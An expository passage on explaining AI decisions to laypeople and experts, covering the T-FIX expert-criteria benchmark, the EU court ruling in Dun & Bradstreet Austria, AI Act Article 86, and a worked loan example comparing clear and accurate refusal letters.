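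*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations against criteria that ten experts in medicine, psychology and cosmology helped to write. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that people over 65 are at greater risk. A language model splits an explanation into claims and discards any that the patient's data don't support. It then gives each remaining claim 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well it matches a criterion. The final score is the average over all claims, counting discarded ones as 0, so four claims worth 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would give 0.625.

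Models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 0.66 and 0.92 on explanations of the emotion in a comment, but only between 0.30 and 0.56 on sepsis. More accurate models did not reliably give more expert-like reasons.

This method takes little effort to use and finds explanations that a specialist would dismiss. But like the doctors who judged X-ray models, it gives high scores to the reasons an expert would give, whether or not the model used them. An explanation that accurately showed the model had relied on an irrelevant detail in the patient's file would score badly.

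Neither project tested whether a model can predict what a layperson will misunderstand. This prediction may be especially hard for a model trained on far more technical text than any applicant has read. A model could reasonably screen drafts for undefined terms or missing reasons before people read them. Before replacing those readers with a model, a developer would have to show that it predicts how real readers score on a comprehension test.

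### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the choice of reader is partly a legal question. The main case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the assessment told her little except that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

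When she tried to enforce that decision, another court appointed an expert to say what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. This material would be much more useful to a statistician than to most phone customers.

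The Court took the customer as the intended reader. According to the ruling, as quoted by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, a person can ask for a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to "understand and challenge" the decision. The Court reasoned that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. According to the law firm Inventa, companies do not have to disclose source code or exact formulas.

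The ruling fits the division of labour well. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, which someone with access to the system has to check, while "intelligible" depends on the person who receives it. Neither a plausible falsehood nor an unreadable formula meets both requirements. The expert's list is still useful because data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. In effect, the customer can receive a clear explanation, and the people who can verify it can receive a technical record.

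The ruling concerns the General Data Protection Regulation and decisions a company makes solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

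It is uncertain how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act applies in general. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the rules in the Act's third chapter for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk.

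### When the clear text leaves something out

The hardest choice is between an accurate text that the reader can't follow and a clear one that omits something important. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25% and gives these invented results for one applicant:

| Application | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months, low balance | 70% | Refused |
| 24 months, low balance | 40% | Refused |
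| 48 months, higher balance | 45% | Refused |
| 24 months, higher balance | 20% | Approved |

The clear letter gives the loan's length as the main reason. The accurate letter explains that the effect of the length depends on the balance, and lists the contribution of each input and of the two together.

Someone who trusts experts would reject the clear letter because it would lead the applicant to ask for a 24-month loan and be refused again. Someone who sides with the reader would answer that the accurate letter is even less informative in practice, because an applicant who can't follow it learns nothing. Both failures are real. Someone who wants better measurement would give each letter to a group of applicants and count how many then choose a change that leads to approval. Both letters in this example might do badly on that test.

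The bank can often avoid choosing between the expert and the applicant by explaining what would have changed the decision instead of how the model combines its inputs. It could write, "A shorter loan and a higher balance together would have been enough, but a shorter loan alone would not." An expert can confirm this from the table, and the applicant can understand it without knowing how the model works.

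Sometimes no such sentence exists, for example because dozens of inputs each contributed a little and no small change would reverse the decision. The choice then depends on how the omission would affect what the reader does. If the reader would act the same way regardless, the bank should send the clear text and offer the details on request. If the omission could lead to serious harm, for example because a patient might stop taking a medicine, the experts' objection should prevail. The clear text should not go out on its own, and a clinician should talk the patient through what it leaves out.

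The bank could likewise tell the applicant that no single change would have been enough and offer her a conversation with someone who can go through the file. Doing this often is expensive. A bank that regularly can't find an explanation that is both true and understandable has a good reason to use a simpler model.
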